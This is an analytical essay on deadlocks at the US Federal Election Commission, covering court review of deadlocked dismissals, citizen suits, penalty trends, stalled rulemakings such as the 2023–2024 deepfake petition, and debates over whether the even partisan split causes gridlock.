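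This is a legal fiction, and the court had already explained one limit on it in a footnote to *Common Cause v. FEC* (1988). The court wrote that a statement by fewer than four commissioners is not an official decision of the Commission. The views of three members therefore count as the FEC's explanation when a complainant sues, but they do not bind the FEC in later cases.

Review under this system is lenient. End Citizens United alleged in a second complaint that Scott had coordinated with New Republican on two television ads in May and June 2018. His successor as head of the super PAC swore that she had placed them without consulting him or his campaign. The General Counsel found no evidence of coordination beyond the timing, and the controlling commissioners relied on that analysis. All three appeals judges upheld the dismissal, including Cornelia Pillard, who has written at length in favor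 of stronger review.

Even a complainant who wins in court cannot make the FEC investigate. The court sends the case back, and the commissioners have 30 days to comply with its ruling. If they deadlock again or do nothing, the complainant may bring a citizen suit, a lawsuit in her own name against the alleged violator. Kessler could then sue Ohio Futures at her own expense and try to prove the allegations the FEC had declined to investigate.

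Pillard describes the four-vote rule, judicial review and the citizen suit as parts of one design. On this view, Congress expected deadlocks and provided judicial review and the citizen suit to keep a bloc of three from nullifying the law by refusing to act. Since 2018, however, the D.C. Circuit has allowed the controlling commissioners to prevent review by choosing their reasons carefully.

### How prosecutorial discretion ended review

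Prosecutorial discretion is an agency's freedom to decline a case for practical reasons, such as cost, weak evidence or more urgent work, whether or not someone broke the law. In the leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they have no power to review such refusals, because an agency knows better than a court how to spend its money and staff time. It added that Congress could rebut the presumption by writing enforcement guidelines into a statute.

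In 2018, the D.C. Circuit applied *Chaney* to the deadlocked FEC case against the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity, a nonprofit group. The case had ended without a penalty, and the controlling commissioners had based their decision entirely on prosecutorial discretion. Two of the three judges on the panel held that no court could review that decision because FECA contains no standard for judging how the FEC uses its discretion. They also relied on the clause saying that the FEC "may" file a lawsuit, which they read as leaving the choice to the agency. According to Judge Pillard, who dissented, no party had argued for this position and the FEC had disclaimed it.

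In a statement that appeared on Election Law Blog, a commissioner protested that colleagues could now avoid court review by adding "a few newly conjured magic words about prosecutorial discretion" to any dismissal. The next case tested whether a brief mention of prosecutorial discretion was enough to prevent review.

In *Citizens for Responsibility v. FEC* (2021), which lawyers call *New Models*, Judge Rao wrote the majority opinion and Judge Millett dissented. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, had filed a complaint in 2014 about New Models, a nonprofit that gave nearly $3.1 million to super PACs in 2012. That was 68.5% of its spending that year, and CREW argued that New Models should have registered as a political committee. The FEC's General Counsel recommended finding reason to believe that New Models had broken the law. With one seat empty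 and one commissioner recused, the commissioners split 2–2, and all four then voted to close the file.

The two Republicans who had voted no explained their votes in 32 pages, almost all of them legal analysis concluding that New Models was not a political committee. In the last paragraph they added that they were also declining the case as a matter of prosecutorial discretion. They gave their reasons in a footnote of nearly 100 words, saying that the events were old and the group appeared to be inactive.

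Neomi Rao wrote for the majority that a court cannot review a dismissal that rests even partly on discretion. If judges corrected the legal analysis, the practical reasons for dismissal would remain and the case would still be over. She also relied on a Supreme Court ruling about mixed reasons. Judges cannot review a prosecutor's decision to drop a case because he believes the law will not support a conviction, even though they are well qualified to assess that belief. CREW had stressed how briefly the commissioners mentioned discretion, but Rao answered that the right to review cannot depend on an agency's "prose composition".

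CREW asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and in December 2022 a majority of the participating judges declined. The opinions published with that order, *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission* (2022), contain the fullest exchange between the two sides. Rao, joined by three colleagues, wrote that critics were blaming the court for a choice Congress made. In her view, FECA puts a series of "vetogates" before enforcement, and anyone who objects that half the Commission can stop a case is objecting to the four-vote rule.

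Patricia Millett, joined by Pillard, answered that the ruling gave a minority of commissioners "a judicial-review kill switch", because they could publish long readings of the law that candidates and donors would follow, then prevent any court from reviewing those readings by adding a sentence at the end. She considered New Models an especially bad example because the two Republicans had measured the group's purpose by its lifetime spending instead of its spending in the election year, a method that a district judge had rejected the year before. Rao replied that they had cited the judge's decision and applied its reasoning.

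Pillard has made the most detailed case against both rulings. She argues that *Chaney* protects decisions by an agency, and that FECA requires a majority vote for any Commission decision. Three commissioners can block action, but that doesn't mean they can exercise the FEC's discretion on its behalf. The vote on the Scott complaint supports her point. A motion to dismiss the late-filing charges under *Chaney* failed 3–3. The court nevertheless treated discretion as the agency's reason for dismissing the complaint.

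Rao replied that if three commissioners' reading of the statute counts as the FEC's, their practical judgment should count too. Judges had treated the legal reasons of three commissioners as the agency's since 1987, and nobody on Pillard's side wanted to end that practice. Pillard answered that a statement of reasons only explains why the Commission is deadlocked. Judges began requiring such statements to make review possible, so she thought it "perverse" to let commissioners use them to prevent it. Both judges supported their opposite conclusions by quoting the same *Common Cause* footnote about the benefits of FECA's balanced bipartisan structure.

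They also disagreed about *FEC v. Akins* (1998), in which the Supreme Court allowed voters to challenge an FEC dismissal but recognized that the agency keeps its prosecutorial discretion. The justices wrote that if the agency has misread the law, a court should send the case back, even though the commissioners might then reach the same result for a lawful reason. That passage fits Pillard's position better, because it supports correcting a legal error even if the outcome may not change. But the dismissal in *Akins* was based on a reading of the statute, so the justices did not have to decide what happens when the commissioners have already given a separate practical reason.

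Pillard also argued that the practical worry behind *Chaney*, that judges would redirect an agency's staff and money, does not apply to FECA because a citizen suit uses neither. Her narrower, textual argument is that the word "may", on which the 2018 majority relied, appears in the clause about filing lawsuits, the last stage of a case. At the first stage, the statute provides that the FEC "shall" investigate. However, that duty arises only after four commissioners have found reason to believe, so it doesn't oblige any of them to vote yes.

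The judges also disputed how often commissioners use this protection. Millett reported that since the 2018 ruling, commissioners had cited prosecutorial discretion in about two-thirds of the cases that the FEC dismissed against its General Counsel's recommendation. Rao called the concern overstated and cited four dismissals since *New Models* whose explanations did not mention discretion. Weintraub and three Republicans had signed one of those explanations, so that dismissal had majority support. Millett's figure is the better evidence because it covers a whole class of cases, but it does not show how many commissioners cited discretion to avoid judicial review and how many had real doubts about a case's cost or age.

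### The rehearing that has produced no decision

The Scott case gave the D.C. Circuit another chance to reconsider, and three judges ruled on it in January 2024. Rao and Gregory Katsas held that they could not review the dismissal of the first complaint, because the controlling commissioners had cited a backlog of cases and the expense of an investigation. Pillard dissented on that complaint. She added that at least the fundraising charges were open to review, because the commissioners had dismissed them on their merits and invoked discretion only for the late-filing charges. Rao read the commissioners' statement as invoking discretion for the whole complaint.

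End Citizens United (2024) told the court that the FEC did not appear in the case until March 8, 2024, when it responded to the request for a rehearing. New Republican had defended the dismissals in the agency's place. Since the FEC needs four votes to defend such a suit, at least one commissioner from outside the Republican bloc must eventually have agreed that the agency should take part.

On October 15, 2024, the full court withdrew the three-judge ruling and agreed to rehear the case *en banc*, meaning before all its active judges. The D.C. Circuit's order in *End Citizens United PAC v. Federal Election Commission and New Republican PAC* (2024) lists eleven judges. Three of them (Michelle Childs, Florence Pan and Bradley Garcia) did not take part in the 2022 vote, so the court's refusal then is a poor guide to the result.

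The judges heard argument for nearly three hours in February 2025, according to a Law360 report on End Citizens United's *In the News* page. Several were skeptical of the 2018 and 2021 rulings. Childs worried that commissioners could "always inject prosecutorial discretion" into future decisions. Other judges asked whether End Citizens United had standing, meaning whether the dismissals had harmed it enough to give it a right to sue. If the court decides it did not, it could end the case without ruling on discretion.

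The judges had still not issued an opinion by July 10, 2026, when The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, published *What Happened to End Citizens United PAC v. FEC?* The post called the delay quite unusual for this court and raised the possibility that no single rationale had majority support. The FEC's page for the case lists no later decision. For now, the January 2024 ruling has no force, but the 2018 and 2021 decisions still bind the district judges who hear these suits.

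For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The D.C. Circuit applied the doctrine even to readings that only three commissioners held, a practice critics call "deadlock deference". In June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean. The effect of that ruling on deadlock deference is also unsettled.

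*Loper Bright* did not mention the FEC, and the D.C. Circuit has not settled how it applies to controlling commissioners. The Brennan Center (2024), a legal institute that favors stronger campaign finance law, cited it to the judges in the Scott case. The decision's reasoning seems to end deference to those commissioners on questions of law, since there is little reason to give three commissioners more weight than a unanimous agency would receive. Courts would probably still be lenient in reviewing findings about evidence, like those in the dispute over Scott's advertisements.

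*Loper Bright* does not help a complainant whose case ended on grounds of discretion, because the judge never reaches the meaning of the statute. It may even encourage commissioners to rely on discretion, since those who can no longer count on deference to their legal reading have more reason to add a sentence about cost or delay to their explanation.

### Keeping the file open

If the FEC has not acted within 120 days of receiving a complaint, FECA also lets the complainant ask a court to declare the "failure to act" contrary to law. If the court does so and the FEC does not comply within 30 days, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly. After *New Models*, a suit over inaction has an advantage because there is no dismissal or statement of reasons in which the controlling commissioners could invoke prosecutorial discretion.

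When a vote on reason to believe fails 3–3, the three commissioners who voted yes can keep this path open by voting against closing the file. The case then stays open and therefore confidential. After 120 days the complainant sues the agency. If three commissioners then decline to vote for a defense, nobody appears for the agency, and the judge enters a default judgment against it for failing to appear. The 30 days pass with no visible action, and the complainant can take the alleged violator to court.

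Rao objected to this practice in her 2022 opinion, writing that in several cases commissioners had relied on discretion to block enforcement and the FEC had not made the decision public. This left the complainant, the accused and the judge "in the dark". District judges assumed that any vote would be on the public record, found none, and allowed citizen suits to proceed. Some of the accused learned only through freedom-of-information requests that the commissioners had voted. In one case the judge received evidence of a vote a week after the order against the FEC, and "regrettably" ruled that the accused group had asked to join the case too late.

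Weintraub defended both parts of the practice. She wrote that nothing obliges a commissioner to vote to defend a lawsuit she considers indefensible. She also denied that a deadlock dismisses a case by itself, since a case is dismissed only when commissioners then vote to dismiss it. Rao took the opposite view in the Scott case, writing that FECA required dismissal when there were not four votes to investigate.

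The dispute is over whether a failed vote already amounts to a dismissal. If it does, closing the file is a formality, and refusing to close it conceals that the case is over. If dismissal requires a separate decision, a deadlocked case is still pending, and commissioners may reasonably wait for a compromise or for a colleague to change their mind. Judges first addressed the question in detail in a case about Heritage Action for America, the advocacy arm of a conservative research group.

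The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that brings many of these suits, filed a complaint against Heritage Action. In April 2021 the commissioners voted 3–3 on whether there was reason to believe the group had broken the law. They then voted 3–3 on whether to close the file, so the case stayed open. The center won a default judgment against the FEC and in 2022 sued Heritage Action directly. Heritage Action sued the FEC for concealing the vote.

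Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided the two suits together in *Heritage Action for America v. Federal Election Commission* (2023). He treated the 3–3 vote on reason to believe as a "deadlock dismissal" and held that the FEC had acted unlawfully by failing to disclose it. He also held that he had no jurisdiction over the center's suit against Heritage Action.

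Rao's explanation that the refusals were a response to *New Models* can be only partly right here, because the Heritage Action votes took place in the same month as that decision. The 2018 ruling had already given commissioners who favored enforcement reason to expect that a closed case would never be reviewed.

The D.C. Circuit weakened the tactic further in *Campaign Legal Center v. 45Committee* (2024). The center had obtained an order against the FEC over its complaint about 45Committee, a nonprofit that spent money on the 2016 presidential race, and then sued the group itself. The court held that the citizen suit could not proceed because the FEC had complied with the order by voting on reason to believe, even though the vote failed. An open file now helps a complainant much less, because a single deadlocked vote can be enough to comply with a court order.

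### Giffords, the NRA and the charge of weaponization

One citizen suit survived longer. Giffords, a gun safety group that former congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords founded, filed four complaints with the FEC over nine months. According to the FEC's summary, the complaints alleged that the National Rifle Association (NRA) had used shell corporations and shared vendors to coordinate its spending with at least seven federal candidates. In April 2019, the group sued the FEC for failing to act on them.

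The FEC lost its quorum a few months later. After it regained one, the commissioners deadlocked on the complaints, but the file remained open. On September 30, 2021, the district court ruled that the FEC had unreasonably delayed considering the complaints. The FEC did not satisfy the court within the time allowed, and Giffords sued the NRA and others, including the campaign of Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. The FEC later dismissed the complaints and released the file, according to Giffords (2026).

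The NRA asked the district court to set aside the judgment against the FEC. It argued, as the NRA (2026) put it on appeal, that the deadlocked votes were "acts", so the FEC had not failed to act and Giffords had no right to a citizen suit. Josh Hawley for Senate's *Motion to Dismiss* (2025) made a similar argument in the citizen suit itself. It relied on the D.C. Circuit's decisions in the 45Committee and Heritage Action cases and called Giffords's suit void from the start.

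The district court refused the NRA's request in April 2025. On appeal, the Trump administration's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) alleged weaponization. The Institute for Free Speech, which filed its own brief with former commissioner Bradley Smith, explained why opponents of leaving such cases open object to the practice. By its account, the commissioners who wanted to enforce the law lost under a rule that Congress wrote to prevent partisan enforcement, then blocked a "normally routine vote to close the file" so that the judge would not learn that the FEC was finished with the case. The institute said the judge therefore thought the agency had failed to act and let Giffords sue a political enemy.

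CREW (2026) rejected the charge and defended commissioners who withhold the votes needed to close a file. It argued that the district court was right in 2021 to find, in CREW's summary, that a deadlocked FEC, unable to move toward a bipartisan compromise, had failed to act. The FEC's lawyers also opposed the NRA. In the headings of their brief, FEC (2026), they denied that the agency had colluded with Giffords and argued that the NRA had misread the precedents on deadlock dismissals.

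The charge of concealment is stronger in some cases than in others. Where the FEC never appeared in court, judges ruled without knowing that a vote had taken place, and the accused groups had no chance to tell them. That is hard to defend, whatever one thinks about closing files. In the Giffords case, the FEC did appear and filed motions. CREW describes the 2021 ruling as being about a deadlocked agency, and the judge released it with redactions, which suggests that the court had seen confidential material. The NRA objects in its brief that neither side told the judge that the deadlocked votes were "acts", but that is largely a disagreement about the legal meaning of the votes.

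The word "weaponization" also covers two separate objections. One is that commissioners hid the state of a case from the court, and Judge Nichols agreed in *Heritage Action* that such secrecy is unlawful. The other is that a citizen suit lets a political opponent pursue someone when four commissioners would not vote to do so. But Congress created the citizen suit for cases that the FEC declines to pursue, and a plaintiff must first persuade a judge that the agency violated the law, then prove her own case against the accused. This second objection is to the remedy in FECA, regardless of which commissioners voted to keep the file open.

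On September 4, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the NRA. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission Opinion* page, the NRA could not properly appeal because it had not been a party to Giffords's suit against the FEC. The judgment that allowed the citizen suit therefore stands, but the ruling does not settle whether a deadlocked vote counts as action while the file is still open. The defendants can pursue that question only in the citizen suit, where Hawley's campaign had already raised it.

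## What deadlock has done to penalties, rules and legal advice

The FEC negotiated about $2.6 million a year in penalties from fiscal 2001 to 2007, and about $830,000 a year from 2009 to 2025. Deadlocks became more common after 2007, and they may have contributed to the drop because three commissioners can end a case without a penalty. But the FEC's own figures also point to other possible causes.

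The enforcement statistics in FEC (2026) go back to fiscal 1977. Each row below averages the yearly figures for Matters Under Review, the cases that go through the full enforcement process. (A federal fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2025 had seven months with a quorum and five without.)

| Fiscal years | Cases closed per year | Settlements per year | Share of closed cases settled | Average penalty per settlement | Total penalties per year |
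| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1977–1989 | 189 | 85 | 45% | $2,000 | $166,000 |
| 1995–2000 | 204 | 55 | 27% | $21,200 | $1.17 million |
| 2001–2007 | 107 | 39 | 36% | $65,900 | $2.57 million |
| 2008 | 71 | 23 | 32% | $103,700 | $2.39 million |
| 2009–2019 | 145 | 24 | 16% | $32,700 | $781,000 |
| 2020–2025 | 145 | 25 | 17% | $36,500 | $912,000 |

The table omits 1990–1994 because the FEC's counts of closed cases are incomplete for most of those years. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation, so the fall after 2008 was larger in real terms.

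### Why penalties fell

In fiscal 2007 the FEC closed 165 cases and negotiated $4.0 million in penalties across 55 settlements. In fiscal 2009 it closed more cases, 228, but negotiated $807,100 across 31 settlements.

How far penalties fell depends on the starting point. More than half of the penalty money for 2001–2007 came in fiscal 2006 and 2007, and without those two years the average is about $1.7 million a year, still twice the later level. Measured from the late 1990s, the total fell by only about 30%, and the average settlement was larger after 2008 than before. The share of cases that settled is also a poor guide to deadlock. It was only 21% in fiscal 1997–1999, even though, according to a review that Smith cites, just 2.6% of votes from 1993 to 1999 ended 3–3 or 3–2.

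The separate programs for late reports and simple disputes, which began in 2000, changed the mix of cases. That probably explains why the FEC closed fewer cases in the main process after 2000 and why the average penalty rose, since many small violations went elsewhere. It cannot explain a fall that began eight years later. But the fines for late reports offer a useful comparison, because commissioners rarely disagree about them. They also fell, from about $449,000 a year in 2001–2007 to $289,000 in 2009–2019, so something other than deadlock may have been pulling penalties down. (They later recovered to about $776,000 a year.)

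The Supreme Court's January 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* allowed corporations and unions to spend their own money on election advertising independent of candidates. This removed one kind of violation, but penalties had already dropped in fiscal 2009.

A change in FEC policy better matches the timing of the drop. Garrett notes that in April 2007 the agency published terms under which people who report their own violations may receive penalties 25% to 75% lower. He also describes trouble filling senior enforcement jobs, but his evidence is from 2015, long after the drop.

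Yearly penalties since 2008 have not followed the deadlock rate. The share of enforcement votes that split dipped in 2014, yet penalties that fiscal year were $206,235, the lowest since 1985. In 2019, when the share peaked, penalties rose to $2.1 million, the highest since 2008.

Between April 2019 and April 2023, 10.3% of closed cases had nothing but deadlocks. About 18% of cases closed in roughly those years ended in a settlement. If every fully deadlocked case had settled instead, that share would have been about 28%, still below the 36% of 2001–2007. Deadlock can also shrink the penalty in cases where the commissioners compromise on a minor charge. Deadlock therefore probably explains part of the fall, though how large a part is unclear from the statistics.

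### Advice that never comes

A failed vote in an enforcement case usually protects the accused, but a failed vote on an advisory opinion gives the requester much less protection. Holman and Winchester explain that someone who follows an approved opinion need not fear FEC enforcement over the activity it covers. If no draft gets four votes, the requester does not get that protection. Smith, who defends ties in enforcement cases, concedes that they are "more troublesome" for advisory opinions, because people may remain unsure of the law and still face prosecution.

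Campaign lawyers have taken a more relaxed view. A post on Inside Political Law (2014) described a tie as "nearly as good as a win" for the person who asked the commission for advice, because if four commissioners won't agree that a plan is illegal, four are unlikely to vote to investigate it. The post added that some courts have in effect disagreed, by letting people whose requests deadlocked sue over the underlying rule because they might still face enforcement. The lawyers' reasoning holds only while the same commissioners, or others who think like them, fill the seats. A commissioner may leave before the five-year statute of limitations runs out, and a complainant may also go to court.

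Deadlocks on requests for legal advice used to be uncommon. A 2013 study by Franz, which Smith cites, found that the commissioners deadlocked on 3.7% of requests from 1977 through 2012. The rate was above 6% in every year but one from 2006 to 2012, and reached 20% in 2012. The Brennan Center later reviewed all 1,996 requests from 1975 to 2018 and counted a deadlock whenever the FEC left at least one question unanswered. By that definition, the yearly rate averaged 4.9% through 2007 and 24.1% from 2008. The FEC still answered straightforward requests but deadlocked on new or controversial questions.

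Holman and Winchester's much higher figure for 2012 is a share of votes, and one request can produce several failed votes. Dranias, a lawyer at the Goldwater Institute, a conservative advocacy group, described a case in which a grassroots group submitted 11 proposed ads. The commissioners split on two draft opinions, then approved a third in which they said they could not decide whether the law covered five of the ads.

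### Disclosure after *Citizens United*

When a vote on a regulation fails, the existing regulation stays in force. That does little harm if the regulation still matches the law, but the commissioners may need four votes to update it after a court or Congress changes the law. They were in that position after *Citizens United*, in which the Supreme Court upheld the disclosure requirements for independent spending by corporations and unions but struck down the ban on that spending, which was still in the FEC's regulations.

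In February 2010 the FEC indicated that new rules were coming. On January 20, 2011, almost a year after the *Citizens United* ruling, the commissioners considered two drafts of a notice proposing them. The Democratic bloc's Draft A ran to 143 pages and included questions about stronger disclosure and companies with foreign investment. The Republicans' Draft B dealt only with the ban the ruling had struck down. The commissioners deadlocked 3–3 along party lines, and neither draft passed (DeLacy 2011, *FEC Citizens United Rulemaking*).

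Each bloc could have gotten part of what it wanted by voting for the other's draft. In *On Notice of Proposed Citizens United Rulemaking*, the Republicans Hunter, McGahn and Petersen (2011) complained that without a rulemaking the FEC couldn't answer even basic questions about the regulations in its publications and seminars. The Democrats had reason to refuse the Republican draft, because passing the narrow rule would have left them with nothing to trade for disclosure.

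In June 2011 the commissioners agreed to invite comment on two petitions. The James Madison Center for Free Speech wanted the ban removed from the regulations. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic congressman from Maryland, wanted groups that spend independently to disclose more about their donors. Weintraub (2011), in *Statement of Commissioner Ellen L. Weintraub*, called this a little progress but "not enough". The Madison Center's petition drew three comments.

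That December the commissioners approved a notice proposing to lift the ban. The Federal Register published it on December 27, which was 23 months after the ruling. The commissioners deadlocked 3–3 on Van Hollen's petition. Democracy 21, an advocacy group whose lawyers represented him, pointed out that the deadlock allowed him to sue over the existing rule.

He had already sued over a different disclosure rule, which covered "electioneering communications", broadcast advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election. He won in the district court, but on September 18, 2012, the D.C. Circuit reversed the decision and reinstated the rule. The court said the FEC should have a chance to revise the rule, and that if it did not, the district court should decide whether the rule was arbitrary. The following month, Weintraub moved to begin a rulemaking. The vote was 3–3, with Cynthia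 Bauerly and Steven Walther joining her and Hunter, Donald McGahn and Matthew Petersen opposed, according to Campaigns & Elections' *FEC deadlocks on new rulemaking*. The case went back to the district court.

The tie gave the Republicans the result they wanted on disclosure and left any change to judges. Its main effect on the ban was delay, because the ruling had already made the ban unenforceable. Final rules on corporate and union spending did not reach the commissioners until 2014.

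Congress created a similar gap that year by letting donors give far larger sums to special accounts of the political parties. The FEC never wrote rules on how the parties should report the money, even after two watchdog groups petitioned for them. The delay may have come from a failed vote or from no vote being called. On January 30, 2026, a federal judge ruled that the FEC's failure to act on the petition was unlawful and began setting a deadline, according to Campaign Legal Center (2026), one of the two groups. By then the FEC had too few members to adopt a rule.

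### The deepfake petition

In May 2023 Public Citizen asked the FEC to make clear that its rule on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video made with AI). FECA forbids candidates and their agents to pose as another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party, and forbids anyone to pose as a candidate or party to raise money.

The first vote, on June 22, 2023, was only on whether to ask for public comment. According to the FEC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2023), a memo from its lawyers, the petition met the formal requirements and the notice took no position on the petition's merits. Weintraub's motion to publish the notice failed 3–3, with the Democrats in favor and the Republicans opposed. Gersony (2023) reported in *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content* that one Democrat as well as one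 Republican doubted the agency's authority over AI.

Public Citizen filed an amended petition on July 13. On August 10, seven weeks after the tie, the commissioners voted 6–0 to seek comment on it. They received more than 2,000 comments.

A year later, the three Republicans (Sean Cooksey, Allen Dickerson and Trey Trainor) circulated a draft decision not to write a rule. The commissioners postponed it at two meetings in August 2024. On September 10, Dickerson and Trainor joined two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, in offering a second draft. It would also have turned down the rulemaking, but it included an interpretive rule, a form of guidance without the force of law.

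The commissioners voted on September 19. They disposed of the petition by voting 5–1 for the bipartisan draft, with only Weintraub against, as Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) reported. The interpretive rule also passed 5–1. *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* (Torchinsky and Roberts, 2024) instead describes a first vote of 3–1, with two abstentions, as the refusal of the petition, but three votes could not have decided it either way under the four-vote rule. The 3–1 vote may have been on the Republicans' original draft, which had three sponsors, or on a motion to open a rulemaking.

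Under the interpretive rule, the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation is "technology neutral", so it covers AI-generated media in the same way as a forged signature. The rule does not settle whether a fake video of an opponent speaking counts as misrepresentation, as The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) pointed out. The FEC left that question to individual cases, and it needs four votes to investigate each one.

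The case for refusing to write a new rule on deepfakes was stronger than Public Citizen's reaction suggested. Cooksey argued in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey* that the statute covers lying about who is speaking, which is different from lying about what an opponent said. In an earlier case, the FEC had found reason to believe that a Republican campaign broke the law by mailing a letter on what looked like the Orange County Democrats' letterhead, with its own name in tiny print on the envelope flap. The FEC had generally not acted on false statements in ads that clearly identified their real sponsor. Even Public Citizen accepted that a new rule could not reach deepfakes by outside groups. Still, a convincing video of a candidate's face and voice could mislead viewers about who is speaking, which is why Weintraub thought the FEC's authority was limited but "not nonexistent".

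Some of Cooksey's other arguments were weaker. He cited bills in Congress that would give the FEC this power as evidence that the agency lacked it, but legislators also write bills to remove doubt. He noted that the agency had not yet considered an enforcement case or advisory opinion involving AI. He also noted that careful viewers could still spot many fakes, though that depended on the software of the time.

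Public Citizen's leaders called the decision "spineless and shameful", and Common Dreams' *'Spineless': Democracy Watchdog Condemns FEC Refusal to Act on Election Deepfakes* noted that two Democrats, as well as Republicans, had declined to support the petition. Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard*, defended the outcome as a small bipartisan step and looked to Congress to do more. Deadlock delayed the petition by seven weeks, and a bipartisan majority then rejected it. A commission with an odd number of seats would probably have rejected it too, unless the extra member had agreed with Weintraub and persuaded the two Democrats to change sides.

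At the same meeting, commissioners adopted a regulation on the use of campaign money for candidates' security, according to the agency's press release (FEC, 2024). They can still write rules that benefit both parties' candidates.

### Whether spenders noticed

Critics of the FEC argue that deadlock changes behavior well beyond the deadlocked cases, because political groups take more risks when they expect no penalty. The Inside Political Law post is direct evidence that lawyers took expected deadlock into account when advising clients, but it does not show how many clients acted on the advice.

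The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that requests for FEC advisory opinions had fallen to a historically low number and linked this to gridlock. Commissioners' votes on advisory opinions also fell, from about 42 a year in 2003–2007 to about 20 a year in 2013–2019, by Holman and Winchester's count. Some of that decline was likely even without deadlock, because Congress had rewritten much of campaign finance law in 2002, which raised many new questions in the years that followed. The drop in requests also doesn't show whether people went ahead with their plans, dropped them or relied on a private lawyer.

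The claims about deterrence go beyond what these counts show. Ravel wrote that the FEC's effectiveness had deteriorated over ten years. A former commissioner, in a statement published by the Campaign Legal Center, argued that the agency often could no longer "negotiate penalties that deter". Penalties did become smaller, but they would also have done so if violations had become less serious. To measure lost deterrence, a researcher would have to compare similar groups that expected different treatment from the FEC, or follow the same groups as the Commission's membership changed.

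## Is deadlock a defect or the purpose?

Some defenders of the FEC and some of its harshest critics give the same account of its design. Lee Goodman, then a Republican commissioner, told the New York Times in 2015 that "Congress set this place up to gridlock". Democracy 21, which wanted Congress to close the FEC and start again, concluded in 2002 that Congress largely designed it to fail at enforcement. The Investigative Reporting Workshop, a nonprofit newsroom, reported both statements and quoted two people who disagreed. Trevor Potter, a former Republican commissioner who founded the Campaign Legal Center, wrote that Congress did not design the agency to fail, and Weintraub said that it "was set up to compromise".

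The evidence about what Congress wanted is thin. In Attkisson's broadcast report *Dysfunction at the FEC* (2020), the reform advocate Meredith McGehee said that Scott, a Republican leader, had proposed a commission of five, but that Hays, a powerful House Democrat, vowed to make it "three and three so it has to tie". She was repeating the story more than forty years later. The Congressional Research Service (2015) gives a more respectable motive, saying that Congress settled on an even number while debating how to insulate the agency from political pressure. Both accounts could be true, since a congressman who wanted a weak agency and a senator who feared a partisan one could have voted for the same six seats.

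The motives behind the design in the 1970s don't settle whether it works well now. The usual case against it has four premises: the even split causes deadlock, deadlock protects the parties, deadlock leaves the law unenforced, and a different structure would do better.

### Did the structure cause the rise?

The four-vote rule dates from 1976, and commissioners rarely deadlocked under it for three decades. This record is central to Smith's defense of the rule. He compares its critics to a stopped clock, pointing out that they were already calling the design "a recipe for stalemate" in 2002, when by his figures about one enforcement vote in thirty split.

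Smith also suggested in 2019 that the higher rates of recent years might be only "a brief aberration". By then they had lasted eleven years, and nearly half the cases closed over the next four years still contained a deadlock. But he is right that the rule, which did not change, cannot by itself explain the increase.

Potter, who served under the same rule from 1991 to 1995, can remember only one deadlocked enforcement case, though there were probably more, since a small share of votes did split in the 1990s. In an article published by the Campaign Legal Center, he described a colleague who voted with him because the accused had crossed the line, then warned him that "you better vote with me next time, when it's one of yours", which Potter did.

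That bargain depends on both parties wanting violations punished. Each can then offer votes against its own side in exchange for votes against the other. If three commissioners would rather see nobody punished, the other three have nothing to offer them. Weintraub wrote in 2019 that "the advantage always falls to those who want to do less". The four-vote rule creates this advantage, because three commissioners can block enforcement, while three who favor it need a fourth vote.

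Weintraub joined the FEC in 2002, so she served both before and after the change. In *On the Voting Decisions of FEC Commissioners* (2022), she blamed "a fresh crop of anti-enforcement commissioners" who arrived in 2008. She described the attitude of the three new Republicans, Donald McGahn, Caroline Hunter and Matthew Petersen, to the Investigative Reporting Workshop as "You can agree with us or we can split. Either way, we win." McGahn came close to confirming this in 2011, when he was accused of not enforcing the law as Congress had passed it. He answered, "I plead guilty as charged", but added that he would enforce the law as the courts had upheld it.

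Potter and Ravel (2021), in a letter to congressional leaders, wrote that the appointments came from a decision by members of Congress who opposed regulation to recommend commissioners who shared their views. They cited a New York Times report about Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, who had lost a court challenge to the 2002 campaign finance law. His former chief of staff said the FEC was the only agency he knew of where McConnell had personally interviewed every candidate. Later choices fit this account. Allen Dickerson, whom President Trump nominated in 2020, was legal director of Smith's Institute for Free Speech, according to Roll Call's *Senate panel approves nominees to fill all FEC vacancies*.

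Changes in the law are a competing explanation for the deadlocks. In *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007), the Supreme Court wrote that where the First Amendment is at stake, "the tie goes to the speaker, not the censor". Petersen and Hunter quoted the line in 2019 to explain why they would investigate only when an allegation rested on more than speculation and described conduct that the law clearly prohibits. The timing fits this explanation, since the Court's decision came a year before the first jump in deadlocks.

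*Citizens United* does not explain the first jump well, because in Holman and Winchester's yearly figures the share of enforcement votes that split had already risen sharply in 2008 and 2009, before the Court decided the case in January 2010. It is a more plausible cause of the second jump, in 2013. In late 2013 and 2014, the commissioners voted on several complaints about nonprofit groups that had spent heavily in the 2010 elections, and they split on whether those groups should have registered as political committees.

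A slower trend also affected agencies across the government. In *Partisan Balance With Bite*, Feinstein and Hemel (2018) studied agencies where the law limits how many members may come from one party. Their results are consistent with "partisan sort", in which party and ideology became more closely linked, so members appointed from the party opposing the president became more likely to share that party's views. Presidents could once more easily find a Democrat who disliked regulation or a Republican who liked it. But the sorting was gradual, and the FEC's first jump happened within about a year. Sorting may explain why party leaders could find like-minded nominees so easily, but not why the votes changed in 2008.

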